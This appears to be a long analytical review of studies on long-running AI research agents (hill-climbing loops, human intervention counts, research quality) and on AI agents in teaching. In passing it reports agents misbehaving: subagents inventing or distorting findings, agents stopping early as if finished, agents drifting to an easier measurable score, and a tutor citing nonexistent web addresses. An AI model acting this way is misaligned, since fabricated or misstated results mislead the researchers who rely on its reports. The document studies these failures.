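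Chance alone could explain perhaps half of the agent's successes on the plateau. Suppose none of the 29 proposals there had any real effect, and each result was a random draw from the same range as the champion's. The first would have a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the second one in three, and so on. The expected number of new records would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30, or about three, and the agent kept six. Luck also makes later progress look harder, because a champion with a lucky score is difficult to beat even with a slightly better design.

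In Phase 2, the agent discarded an early proposal to trade width for depth, even though it reached 84.11%, higher than the phase's final champion. The published table doesn't include a reason. The run may have used a longer training schedule, since several of the next entries specify 100 epochs (passes through the training photos). But if the result is comparable to the others, the agent discarded its best design.

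The last phase added 0.26 points, and the winning design had 20% more parameters than the one it replaced. Safdar and Saadeldin trained the winning design for only 100 epochs, so nobody knows whether its advantage would survive the full 300. The phase's starting design reached 79.00% with 300 epochs. *XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) reported 82.0% for a 26-million-parameter network that also relies on attention between channels. The training schedules may differ, but Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the agent's design was not close to the state of the art.

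### How the agent chose its next experiment

When a setting could go up or down, the agent usually moved it one step at a time until accuracy fell. For example, it raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to 0.001, and accuracy rose by 0.77 points. Another increase added 0.19 points. The next, to 0.004, lowered accuracy by 0.55 points, so the agent returned to the previous value. This method is efficient if accuracy changes smoothly with the setting.

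Without being prompted, the agent almost always followed a success with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a change to see how much that part contributed. After the 21-point gain, for example, it kept the new layers only in the last stage of the network. Accuracy fell by just 1.11 points, so the new layers in that stage accounted for most of the gain.

The agent was much less willing to leave its current design. In the later phases, every proposal extended the champion, and the agent never returned to a line of work it had discarded, even during a long plateau. The brief also included suggestions such as combining several networks or training a small network to imitate a larger one, which the agent read but never tried on its own.

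Safdar and Saadeldin also report that the failure of a bold proposal made the agent cautious for several turns, even when the brief allowed another bold attempt. This is harder to check because they neither define "bold" nor count the cases. The largest failure in their table doesn't fit the pattern well. In Phase 3, a new attention block cut accuracy by 14.72 points, and the agent's next proposal was another new mechanism, a compressed form of attention adapted from Linformer, a published method. It gained 0.14 points and led to the best design of the phase.

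Once the agent had that design, it got stuck. Its next five proposals were all variations on the compressed attention, and all five failed. The agent wrote in several log entries that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but each time it proposed another variation. The sixth proposal was different. It crashed at the start, and the agent found the cause and fixed it with one line of code. Accuracy was 0.52 points lower, and the researchers then ended the run.

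Other researchers have measured similar gaps between what a model writes and what it does. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model had to score several options by how promising they were and then choose the highest-scoring one. Its reasoning was correct in 89% of cases, but the model did not reliably act on that reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples in which a model navigating a grid correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. Both studies used fairly small models on simple tasks, so they show that such a gap can exist but not how common it is in a stronger model that runs week-long experiments.

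### Settings that reversed at a larger scale

When the project moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the agent kept its old training settings. Three of them turned out to be wrong for the new photos and the larger network.

| Technique | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blends pairs of training photos) | Off: +0.68 points (together with a related technique) | On: +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (makes the training answers slightly less certain) | Off: +0.13 | On: +0.30 |
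| Drop-path (skips random parts of the network during training) | Off: +0.46 | Off: −0.60 |

The agent gained 2.03 points in Phase 2, but 1.07 of them came from turning Mixup and label smoothing back on, which reversed two of its own earlier decisions.

Safdar and Saadeldin had told the agent to "re-tune training recipe at the new scale", according to their record of interventions, yet they classify the renewed tuning as a strength of the model itself. They also can't attribute the reversals to network size alone, because the dataset and parts of the evaluation changed at the same time.

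### What did the agent rediscover?

Safdar and Saadeldin list six findings from the agent's experiments that they believe other researchers had already established, at least in part. For example, the agent found that deep networks beat wide ones with the same number of parameters, and that the feed-forward layers are essential even in a network built around channel attention. They concede that the model may have learned such results during its training, in which case "rediscovery" would overstate what the agent did. The experiments still confirmed that the findings held in this network.

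Safdar and Saadeldin's favourite example is about attention heads, the parallel parts into which a network can split its attention. Using several heads usually helps in ordinary transformers. The agent tried several heads twice, lost 1.13 and 0.36 points, and stayed with one. Safdar and Saadeldin mistakenly write that XCiT uses a single head for the same reason. El-Nouby and colleagues used between 4 and 16 heads in XCiT and found that splitting made the network easier to train and typically improved the results.

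The disagreement may be partly due to different meanings of "head". In XCiT, each head gets its own group of channels, whereas the agent's heads divided up the positions in the photo. The agent tried something closer to XCiT's version in Phase 2, when it sorted the channels into four groups. This lost 0.03 points the first time, when the agent also made the network deeper, and 0.20 the second. The agent's result is therefore better described as a small piece of evidence against a published result than as a rediscovery, and someone would have to repeat the runs before relying on it.

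### Why a keep-or-revert rule is hill-climbing

Hill-climbing is a search method that resembles walking uphill in thick fog. The walker tries a step and goes back if the ground isn't higher. The agent's loop makes one change to the champion, measures the accuracy of the result, and keeps the change only if accuracy improves. The champion's score can never fall, but the search can end on a low hill, where every single change lowers the score, even if a much higher hill is nearby.

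Suppose a new type of layer lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and a slower start to training lowers it by 0.1, but the two together raise it by 0.5. The agent tests the layer and reverts it, then tests the slower start and reverts that too, so it never tests them together. A human researcher might keep the layer for a while and adjust the rest of the network around it.

Safdar and Saadeldin argue that this rule, rather than the model's own tendencies, caused most of the agent's caution. The rule explains why the agent never went back to an older design or combined two failed ideas, since the loop had no step for either, but not why its steps were so small. A single change can be large, and the rule would have accepted a radically different attention mechanism if it had worked. The instruction to change one thing at a time may have contributed, because a new mechanism often needs several other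 settings to change with it. But the agent itself chose to try five variations in a row at the end of Phase 3.

Hill-climbing can work almost as well as a more complex search. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents that used the same model on 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 experiments per run. On the benchmark's scale, a plain hill-climber improved on the starting programs by 0.192 on average, and the best agent, which kept several lines of work open in a search tree, improved on them by 0.193.

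The hill-climber's rank depended on the task. It came first where many small changes helped, but sixth of seven agents where few did. Zou and colleagues built one of the seven themselves. That agent hill-climbed until it stalled, then branched out from several of its best designs. It scored 0.208 overall, but its lead is small, and they sorted the tasks into groups only after the main experiment. Still, such a switch should help with a plateau like the one in Phase 1.

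### Reading papers or changing code?

After the plateau, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent tools to search scientific papers, code repositories and a library of models. In the next phase, 16 of its 21 proposals changed the network's code, compared with 2 of 42 before. The number of papers it cited rose from none to at least 24. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that an agent's productivity depends most on the actions and tools available to it.

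When the agent's literature access changed, the researchers also amended the brief to permit code changes and to require a source for every idea that wasn't the agent's own extrapolation. An agent newly allowed to change code will probably change more of it, whether or not it reads any papers. Safdar and Saadeldin point this out in their limitations section and recommend introducing such changes one at a time.

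It is also uncertain how much the new tools and permissions improved the results. The agent kept 38% of its proposals in Phase 1b and 21% during the plateau before it. If every proposal had the same chance of success, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five. The average successful change in Phase 1b gained 0.19 points, about the same as during the plateau.

In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) tested more directly how an agent's permissions affect its results. Two versions of an agent ran the same keep-or-revert loop, but only one could change the network's architecture. The other could adjust only training settings. The added freedom helped on English text, where architecture changes accounted for 81% of the improvement. On written formulas for drug-like molecules, the restricted agent did better.

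### Did the workflow matter as much as the model?

Safdar and Saadeldin's main conclusion is that, in this run, the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's capability. Their data can't establish this because they changed the workflow several times but never compared models, so they have no estimate of how a better or worse model would have performed.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) varied both. Their agents had 24 hours of training time to improve a small language model, starting from a score of about 0.991. The score measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better.

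| Model that ran the agent | Could change 14 settings | Could edit the code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.990 | 0.981 |

Permission to edit code helped the larger model but not the smaller one, and the larger model was better only when it could edit code. Because the gain depended on having both, neither can be said to have mattered more. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent reached 0.977, about as good as the study's best conventional optimisation program, which used no language model.

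"Workflow" can also mean the rules for searching, and the evidence for those is less favourable. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents the same model, the same hardware and 24 hours to work on machine-learning competitions. Direct access to files and a command line improved results by far the most. Once agents had that access, the choice of search strategy made little difference. The widest gap between any two strategies was 2.71 percentile points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding helper agents did not significantly improve results either. With every frontier model tested, one long session with a few simple tools matched or beat four much more elaborate systems.

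Together, these studies support Safdar and Saadeldin's argument about access, meaning what the agent can read, run and change. Their claim that a different search rule would have produced better research is more doubtful. It may still hold for their project, because competition tasks have many well-known solutions and 24 hours may be too short for an agent to get stuck as theirs did.

### What people did during the run

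Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions, all of which they describe as strategic. They report that the agent made every tactical decision, such as what to try next and how to write the code.

| When | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Start of Phase 1 | Set the question, limits and workflow |
| During Phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job |
| Before Phase 1b | Added literature tools, permitted code changes and required sources |
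| Before Phase 2 | Moved to a harder dataset and a larger network, and told the agent to re-tune |
| During Phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural ideas |
| During Phase 2 | Required a full reading of the log at each session start and introduced the summary |
| Before Phase 3 | Required bold ideas and a check of their novelty, and suggested five directions |
| Start of Phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K |
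| End of Phase 3 | Stopped the run |

This record is more useful than those in most studies of long runs, but it understates how much help the agent received. The appendix describes further repairs, such as the script that blocked training on the login computer and another that simplified the cluster's status messages. It also reports that during active phases, someone spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and getting the agent working again. If all ten weeks were active, that would total 70 to 140 hours.

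Strategy and tactics are also hard to separate. Before Phase 3, the researchers suggested five directions, one of which was low-rank attention, the family that includes the Linformer method. The agent tried versions of all five, and its only two successes in that phase used Linformer. It worked out the details itself, but the researchers had suggested the general approach.

According to the record, the agent also never recognised a plateau and changed course without help. Each time, a person noticed the problem and changed the brief, the tools or the task.

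### Would a different workflow do better?

Safdar and Saadeldin propose five changes for future runs and present them as hypotheses to test:

- Most proposals would still build on the champion, but some would try a neglected direction, return to an older design or combine two failed ideas.
- At fixed intervals, the agent would have to try a mechanism it had never used, however unlikely it was to work.
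- The agent would develop several champions in parallel and compare them after a set number of experiments.
- The log would record the dataset, network size and training length for which each finding held, and a change in any of them would trigger new tests of the most important findings.
- The agent would regularly write a short summary of what it had learned.

The idea of parallel champions has the best support so far. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a single run depends on luck. Eight identical agents worked on the same task, and their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. Each tended to keep refining the kind of solution it had found early, and more computing time did not close the gaps.

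The proposed remedy is to start with four agents and continue with the best one. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the current agent splits into four copies, which keep its files but not its conversation. Each copy works alone for a while, and the run continues with the best one. On 13 tasks with equal budgets, this method scored 0.78 on a combined scale, compared with 0.47 for a single run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs.

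Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on 11 of the tasks. A single run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation alone raised the score to 0.55, splitting alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. So part of the agents' attachment to early ideas seems to come from rereading their own conversation. Clearing it might help less in a set-up like Safdar and Saadeldin's, where the agent has to reread its whole log at the start of each session. The method also drops weaker branches quickly, whereas Safdar and Saadeldin propose keeping rival designs for longer.

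Zou and colleagues found no relation between the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried and its final result, so there is less reason to expect variety alone to help much. Agents that moved further from the starting program did slightly better, as did those that explored in fewer directions.

Regular retesting would address the problem that short training runs can misrank designs. Wijaya trained 20 network designs for five minutes and again for two hours, and the two rankings agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.54). An agent that picks its champion from short runs will therefore sometimes pick the wrong one. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, retesting would most naturally start with the final champion, using the 300-epoch run that they skipped.

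## How much help do long research runs need, and how good are the results?

Safdar and Saadeldin's list of nine interventions left out the daily work of watching for failures. Reports on other long runs also usually count how often a person stepped in but leave out much of the other work people did.

### How often did people step in?

*Deep Researcher Agent* ran for more than 30 days with little supervision. On each of four deep-learning projects, an agent repeatedly planned an experiment, wrote the code, started the training and analysed the result. Together the agents completed more than 500 of these cycles. A person gave a new directive about once every three to five days, mostly for major changes such as moving to another family of network designs. The developers don't specify whether that interval applies to all four projects together or to each one separately, so the total over 30 days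 could be six to ten directives or up to four times as many.

Automatic checks did some work that a person might otherwise have done. Before each full training run, the agent had to complete a trial run, typically of two training steps, to test whether the code worked. The trial stopped 18% of planned experiments, often because a change to the network had left two parts with incompatible sizes. Fewer than 3% of the runs that passed the trial crashed later. During training, an ordinary script checked every 15 minutes that the job was still running, and the framework called the language model only when the job ended. The developers put the model's average cost at $0.08 a day, excluding GPUs.

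In the best project, the agent improved on the starting result by 52% over more than 200 experiments, with most of the gain in the first 50. The developers don't name the measure, so 52% could mean, for example, an error rate that fell from 10% to 4.8% or a score that rose from 20 to 30.4. They give no results for the other three projects. The figures come from the developers' report on their own system, and they didn't record how much time people spent reading logs between directives.

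### Does the need for help fade?

In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate help that should become unnecessary from help that every project needs. Over several weeks, their system of agents for computational materials science studied copper-zinc alloys, which manufacturers use as catalysts for making methanol. The agents had to find out whether molecules that form during the reaction draw zinc atoms to the metal's surface or drive them inward. They made 13,679 tool calls and used about 970 GPU-hours, and people intervened 16 times.

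Fei and colleagues divide total human intervention into two parts, H = H_cap + H_run. H_cap is one-time capability building, meaning corrections that the agents can store and reuse. H_run is the oversight that each new run requires.

| Part | What people did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| H_cap | Corrected the choice of hardware, the rules for stopping processes and the procedure for restarting a calculation | 3 |
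| H_cap | Set a threshold for rejecting physically implausible results | 1 |
| H_run | Set the research question | 1 |
| H_run | Changed the goal | 2 |
| H_run | Approved a decision or resolved an uncertainty | 9 |

By these categories, H_cap is 4 and H_run is 12. Each of the four corrections became a skill file, and none of the four problems returned during the run. Fei and colleagues therefore expect the number of capability-building interventions per project to approach zero over many projects. If nothing new went wrong, ten similar projects would need 4 + 10 × 12 = 124 interventions, or 12.4 each. Even if H_cap fell to zero, a project like this one would still need 12 of its 16 interventions, or three quarters.

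The need for help probably wouldn't fade completely. The rule about stopping processes should carry over to any project on the same computers, but the rejection threshold applies to one kind of surface calculation, so a battery project would need its own. New software also fails in new ways. Fei and colleagues have only one run, so they can show that a correction lasted until the run ended, but not that it helped the next project.

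The boundary between the two parts is also debatable. One of the nine approvals made a uniform sampling density a permanent requirement for the calculations, so it could just as well count as capability building. The list also omits the work of the experts whose knowledge went into the system's original skills.

Some approvals mattered a great deal. The main claim in the draft paper was that formate, one of the molecules, drew zinc to the surface on one face of the crystal and drove it inward on another. A separate auditor agent pointed out that the two faces also had different amounts of formate. A person approved moving computing time to a fairer comparison, and the new calculations overturned the claim. That approval may have taken a minute, but it counts the same as a correction that took an afternoon.

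### Keeping track of progress

Skill files store procedures, but an agent on a long project must also track where the work stands and check whether it is getting closer to the goal. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how to do both. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had the company's Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts statistical patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Established programs such as CLASS already do this, but the new one also had to calculate how its predictions change with each input, which makes fitting a theory to observations much faster.

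The agent kept a progress file with the current status, finished tasks, accuracy figures, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. Mishra-Sharma stresses recording the failed approaches because later sessions will otherwise try them again. *Deep Researcher Agent* runs a greater risk of such repeats because, to save tokens, it keeps only the 15 most recent decisions and a short list of key results. At two to four experiments a day, with one entry for each, 15 entries cover about four to eight days. After that, the agent may have no record that an idea failed.

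For the second need, Mishra-Sharma recommends a test oracle, an independent source of correct answers, which in this case was CLASS. The agent ran the same calculation in CLASS and the new program and looked for differences. The target was agreement within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, the other standard program. After a few days, the new program agreed with CLASS to within 1% on its various outputs. It still didn't match CLASS acceptably in every regime, and Mishra-Sharma calls it not production-grade.

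An oracle can reveal errors only in the cases the agent checks against it. For a while, the agent compared the programs at just one set of cosmological parameters, so it could miss errors elsewhere. It also spent hours on bugs that Mishra-Sharma says a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

The agent still needed human help. Mishra-Sharma advises spending most of one's time on the initial instructions, and checked the agent's progress by phone. An earlier version of the account, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), adds that the agent did not run continuously and needed several restarts. Agents may also stop before finishing a task. Mishra-Sharma's remedy is a loop that asks the agent whether it has really finished and sends it back to work if it hasn't.

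Mishra-Sharma concludes that agents can do months or even years of research work in days. This is based on how long expert groups spent on similar programs, not on a measured trial, and the agent's program was unfinished. Still, Mishra-Sharma, who is not a cosmologist, could not have written the program alone in any reasonable time.

### How long does it take to understand a finished run?

Someone also has to read the results and work out how the agent got them. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents daily or almost daily. The participants' typical runs lasted from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 found it hard to reconstruct what an agent had decided and why.

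The decisions were often small and easy to miss. One researcher discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000, which makes the random error in an average about ten times as large. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found an error in how it had done so.

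Reviewing a run can take longer than the run itself. One researcher's runs took 5 to 30 minutes, and making sense of them took 30 minutes to an hour. The two researchers whose runs could exceed 19 hours spent two hours or more on review. Counting interventions leaves out this time. Asking the agent for a summary helps only partly, because the researcher may not know which decisions to ask about.

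All 12 interviewees said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which displays a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. In a test with 14 researchers, participants rated their own understanding of decisions as better with Atlas and the work as less demanding. The interviews provide little evidence about runs that last for weeks, which would involve many more decisions to reconstruct.

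### Two research questions and two rejections

Judging an agent's research ideally requires a reader who knows the subject well and a question whose answer the agent can't look up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question for six days, and researchers who had written the papers graded the results.

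The agents ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional credit for GPUs, its own computer and web access. Each agent could also start subagents and ask for AI reviews of its drafts.

The first question was whether one can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models may become less accurate when a hospital starts treating a different group of patients, but the correct diagnoses may arrive only months later. The agent had to design an alarm that detects the loss of accuracy without those diagnoses, and show why this kind of model made the method possible.

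The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened three times, but never in the choice of experiments. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable final version.

On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper received a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. In the personality study, the agent picked five traits without a principled reason. Its main measure counted words from a list for each trait, so a model trained on formal text may score high on formality only because it copied the vocabulary. The agent also used few training texts and justified them poorly.

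In the alarm study, the agent tried several signals from inside the model without success, then concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen found largely copied earlier methods. Both papers were hard to read and exceeded the conference's page limit.

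The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' early approaches, but gave up on them quickly. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents spent less than half of their language model budgets.

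The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues note that they had no good paper to test the AI reviewer on, so it may reject everything.

They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Subagents invented or distorted findings five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

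The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They are also co-authors of the study, and some members of its core team openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the reviewers describe specific faults, and AI reviewers independently found many of the same ones. The small sample is a more serious limitation. A rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex had many of the same failures, but this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

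Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues support their findings with a test in which models failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even with a file for notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially on that test over 10 playthroughs. This weakens this part of Kirgis and colleagues' argument, though it doesn't show that the newer models would choose better research data.

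Failed research attempts rarely become public, because developers can submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported all four of their attempts in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth was accepted at a venue that required AI systems as first authors.

### What does Station count as a discovery?

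*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports much better results from Station, a persistent environment that six agents share. The agents use three language models and choose their own research directions. They run experiments, publish papers in an internal archive and build on one another's work. When an agent leaves, a successor can inherit its private notes.

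Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop agents from switching to easier questions. A supervisor agent held each agent to its chosen direction for a minimum period, and every agent had to reassess at regular intervals whether its work would interest human researchers. No human intervened during the runs.

Du and Chung's main test measured whether agents could rediscover published findings. Before the runs began, they divided the findings of three conference papers into 10 to 12 items per paper. The agents received the research question and the experimental materials, but not the findings, and had no internet access. At the end, another agent wrote a report of about 8,000 words. An item counted as rediscovered if the report stated a substantively similar finding and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 graded the reports, and a blinded expert assessment agreed closely with its grades.

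| Question | Findings recovered by Station | By the comparison systems |
|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with memory store information over time? | 41.9% | 0.0–11.1% |

The average was 62.7%. The first paper may have been in some of the models' training data, since it appeared at a 2025 conference. But the comparison systems used the same models and recovered far less, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead. The two new mechanisms explain only part of that lead, because Station still recovered 57.9% of the findings on the first question without them. Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant benefit from helper agents in machine-learning competitions, but Station's agents each pursue their own direction instead of doing part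 of one plan.

A report earns credit for each matching finding and loses none for trivial ones, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that the work was 62.7% as good as the original papers. One of the original authors rated 24 of the agents' other research proposals and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. Chung also co-wrote the paper behind the first question.

Du and Chung ran two further tasks with no paper to rediscover, then searched the results by hand for interesting findings. In one, the agents found that halving the output of certain components in a model's last two layers raised its correct answers about images from 28 to 35 out of 40. Other researchers had independently reported a closely related method.

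### How far does a clear target explain the difference?

Agents have also done poorly on research with a numerical target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

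| Study | How the agents could judge their progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Researcher Agent* | A numerical measure, not named | 52% gain in the best of four projects |
| Mishra-Sharma | Agreement with CLASS | Within 1%, though not in every regime |
| Fei and colleagues | Physical checks, an auditor agent and human approvals | A full paper, with core claims that experts verified |
| Du and Chung | The agents' own judgement | 62.7% of known findings |
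| Owen and Bye | Gain from a new training method | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | AI reviews | Two rejections |

A good target helps an agent locate its errors as well as detect them. When the new cosmology program disagreed with CLASS, the agent could compare intermediate values and find the step where the error began. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also received clear verdicts, but an agent can't work out from "weak reject" which experiment to run next. The same research group had earlier used OpenClaw and an older Claude model to build and publish an iPhone app. Because the group and the type of set-up were similar, the comparison supports the view that well-defined tasks matter.

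A target helps much less when progress requires a new idea. Epoch AI's agents had something to measure and still fell far short. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to speed up the training of a small language model. Some models did far better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The agent in the ten-week run also plateaued, despite having a precise score.

Numerical targets can even draw agents away from the research question. On Station's third task, the agents were supposed to explain how networks store information over time, but they often worked on improving the networks' memory instead, which they could measure with a score.

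The help people gave is another likely reason for the differences. Du and Chung supplied trained networks for the first two tasks. Recovery was lowest on the third, where the agents had to train their own. In the MatHarness project, people approved the main decisions. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to choose their own data and experiments without such approval, and those choices were central to the rejections. Human judgement may therefore have guided the agents partly as a numerical target does in other studies, but the studies differ in too many other ways to measure how much.

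Formal mathematics is different because a computer can check every step of a proof once someone has stated the theorem in a formal language. An AI system can make thousands of failed attempts and still deliver a result that others can trust. No comparable program can check whether five personality traits were a sensible choice. AI's successes with formal proofs are therefore weak evidence that agents can do open-ended experimental research, and the two rejections are equally weak evidence about AI's ability in mathematics.

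## What have persistent agents done in teaching?

Most classroom studies of AI agents cover systems without shell access or scheduled jobs. The typical agent answers questions in a chat window and keeps no memory files about its students. Courses already produce exam scores and grades, which gives classroom researchers an advantage over most people who study research agents.

In the studies, teachers prepare material with AI, agents take part in courses as teammates or instructors, and students use agents as tutors.

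### Preparing teaching material

Alzahrani's persistent agent left 1,488 teaching files, but nobody measured what students learned from them. Material that takes less time to prepare may also be worse, and a count of finished slides or hours saved would not show whether it is. Barshay, who writes about education research, describes one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026). AI saved the teachers time but could undermine learning. Students found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important, and they felt less motivated.

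### An AI teammate over five weeks

In *Out of sync*, student teams spent about ten minutes a week working on problems in a group chat with an agent called Alex Ivy. The researchers randomly assigned nine teams to the Cognitive Agent, a version that challenged quick agreement, and eight to the Supportive Agent, a version that drew in quiet members. The Supportive Agent had instructions not to propose solutions or judge ideas.

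From the second session on, a separate program monitored the chat and signaled the agent when to step in, so the agent acted unprompted, but only while the team was meeting. The platform also limited the agent to about 30% of the messages. Only the agent's name, role and place in the team lasted from week to week, and it had no memory of earlier conversations with particular students.

Each week the researchers collected the chat, a survey and a spoken reflection from each student. The survey asked how helpful the agent had been and how well the team had combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. The researchers also counted certain kinds of words, such as those for positive emotions, in the chat and the reflections. The main analysis covers sessions one, two, four and five because a technical fault affected the third.

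Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the course predicted neither their ratings nor how the ratings changed. The researchers conclude that students kept adjusting their view of the agent to its behaviour. But the behaviour they measured was the amount of text it wrote, so the ratings are weak evidence that students could recognise a good contribution.

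The Supportive Agent couldn't help with the task itself, and it got lower helpfulness ratings in every session. Its teams' opinion of their own collaboration was lower than the other teams' at first but higher by the end. The use of positive words in the spoken reflections followed the same pattern. A researcher who saw only the first session would have concluded that the Supportive Agent was worse for teamwork, which was no longer true a few weeks later.

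It isn't clear that the agent caused the improvement. It may have gradually drawn in the quiet members, or the teams may have bonded over finding it irritating. Some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and the teams that rated it least helpful improved the most. The study measured how students felt about their teamwork, not what they learned.

### An agent as the main instructor

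*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (Simmhan and Kulkarni, 2025) describes an agent with a larger role, as the primary instructor of a 17-student graduate course on cloud computing at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore.

Each 90-minute class began with a short introduction by the human instructor. The students then questioned the agent on their laptops at their own pace, with the instructor's slides beside them. Afterwards they submitted their chat transcripts, wrote quiz questions in groups of four and asked the human instructor their remaining questions. Teaching assistants led a weekly lab, and students took the graded quizzes under supervision and without AI. "Primary instructor" here means that the agent replaced most of the lecture, while people still designed the curriculum, supplied the diagrams and set the assessments.

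A second language model analysed each transcript. It measured coverage as the share of the week's subtopics that the student discussed, and rated depth from 0 (a brief mention) to 3 (a thorough examination). It also counted the words in each student message. Simmhan and Kulkarni compare two early topics that each took three classes.

| Median for the class | Virtualization (20 subtopics) | Cloud service models (21 subtopics) |
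|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.5% | 31.0% |
| Depth | 1.33 | 2.06 |
| Words per student message | 48.2 | 54.4 |

They interpret the change as a move from broad exploration to deeper, more focused inquiry. A rough calculation suggests a less favourable reading, that students put about the same total effort into fewer subtopics. The depth score must average only the subtopics a student discussed, because if the others counted as zero, the second topic's score could not exceed 0.93 at 31% coverage. A typical student therefore discussed about 10.5 subtopics of the first topic at a depth of 1.33, or 14.0 depth points, and about 6.5 subtopics of the second at 2.06, or 13.4 points.

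That would fit Simmhan and Kulkarni's observation that students often spent so long on the first subtopics that they had too little time for the later ones. Greater depth is a doubtful gain if students don't discuss two thirds of the material, unless they catch up elsewhere. The two topics also differed in content. In addition, every student received a report on these measures after each class, so some may have learned to write messages that score well.

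The agent sometimes cited nonexistent web addresses, and its diagrams were slow to appear and often wrong or superficial. Students didn't know how deeply to study each subtopic. Without a common lecture, they also worried about what the graded quizzes would cover, though occasional practice quizzes from the human instructor helped. Simmhan and Kulkarni had not yet compared the measures with quiz results. They describe their agent as reactive, without memory or the ability to check its own answers, and leave agents that can run code to future work.

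### What does a course assistant cost?

*An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026) describes a tutoring system that ran for seven weeks in a master's course at Trinity College Dublin. For each question, the system searched the lecture slides, transcripts and other course materials for the ten most relevant passages, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote an answer with references to them. The 43 students sent 1,889 queries, an average of 43.9 each.

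| | Total | Per student | Per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | €6.23 | €0.14 | €0.003 |
| Server, search, database and other fixed services | about €835 | €19.41 | €0.44 |
| All computing | about €841 | €19.56 | €0.45 |

Tokens were less than 1% of the bill, so twice as many questions would have added only about €6. A class of 86 using the same servers would have cost about €10 per student. O'Regan and Kokaram rented a larger server than they needed and think they could cut the cost by at least 40%, to about €505.

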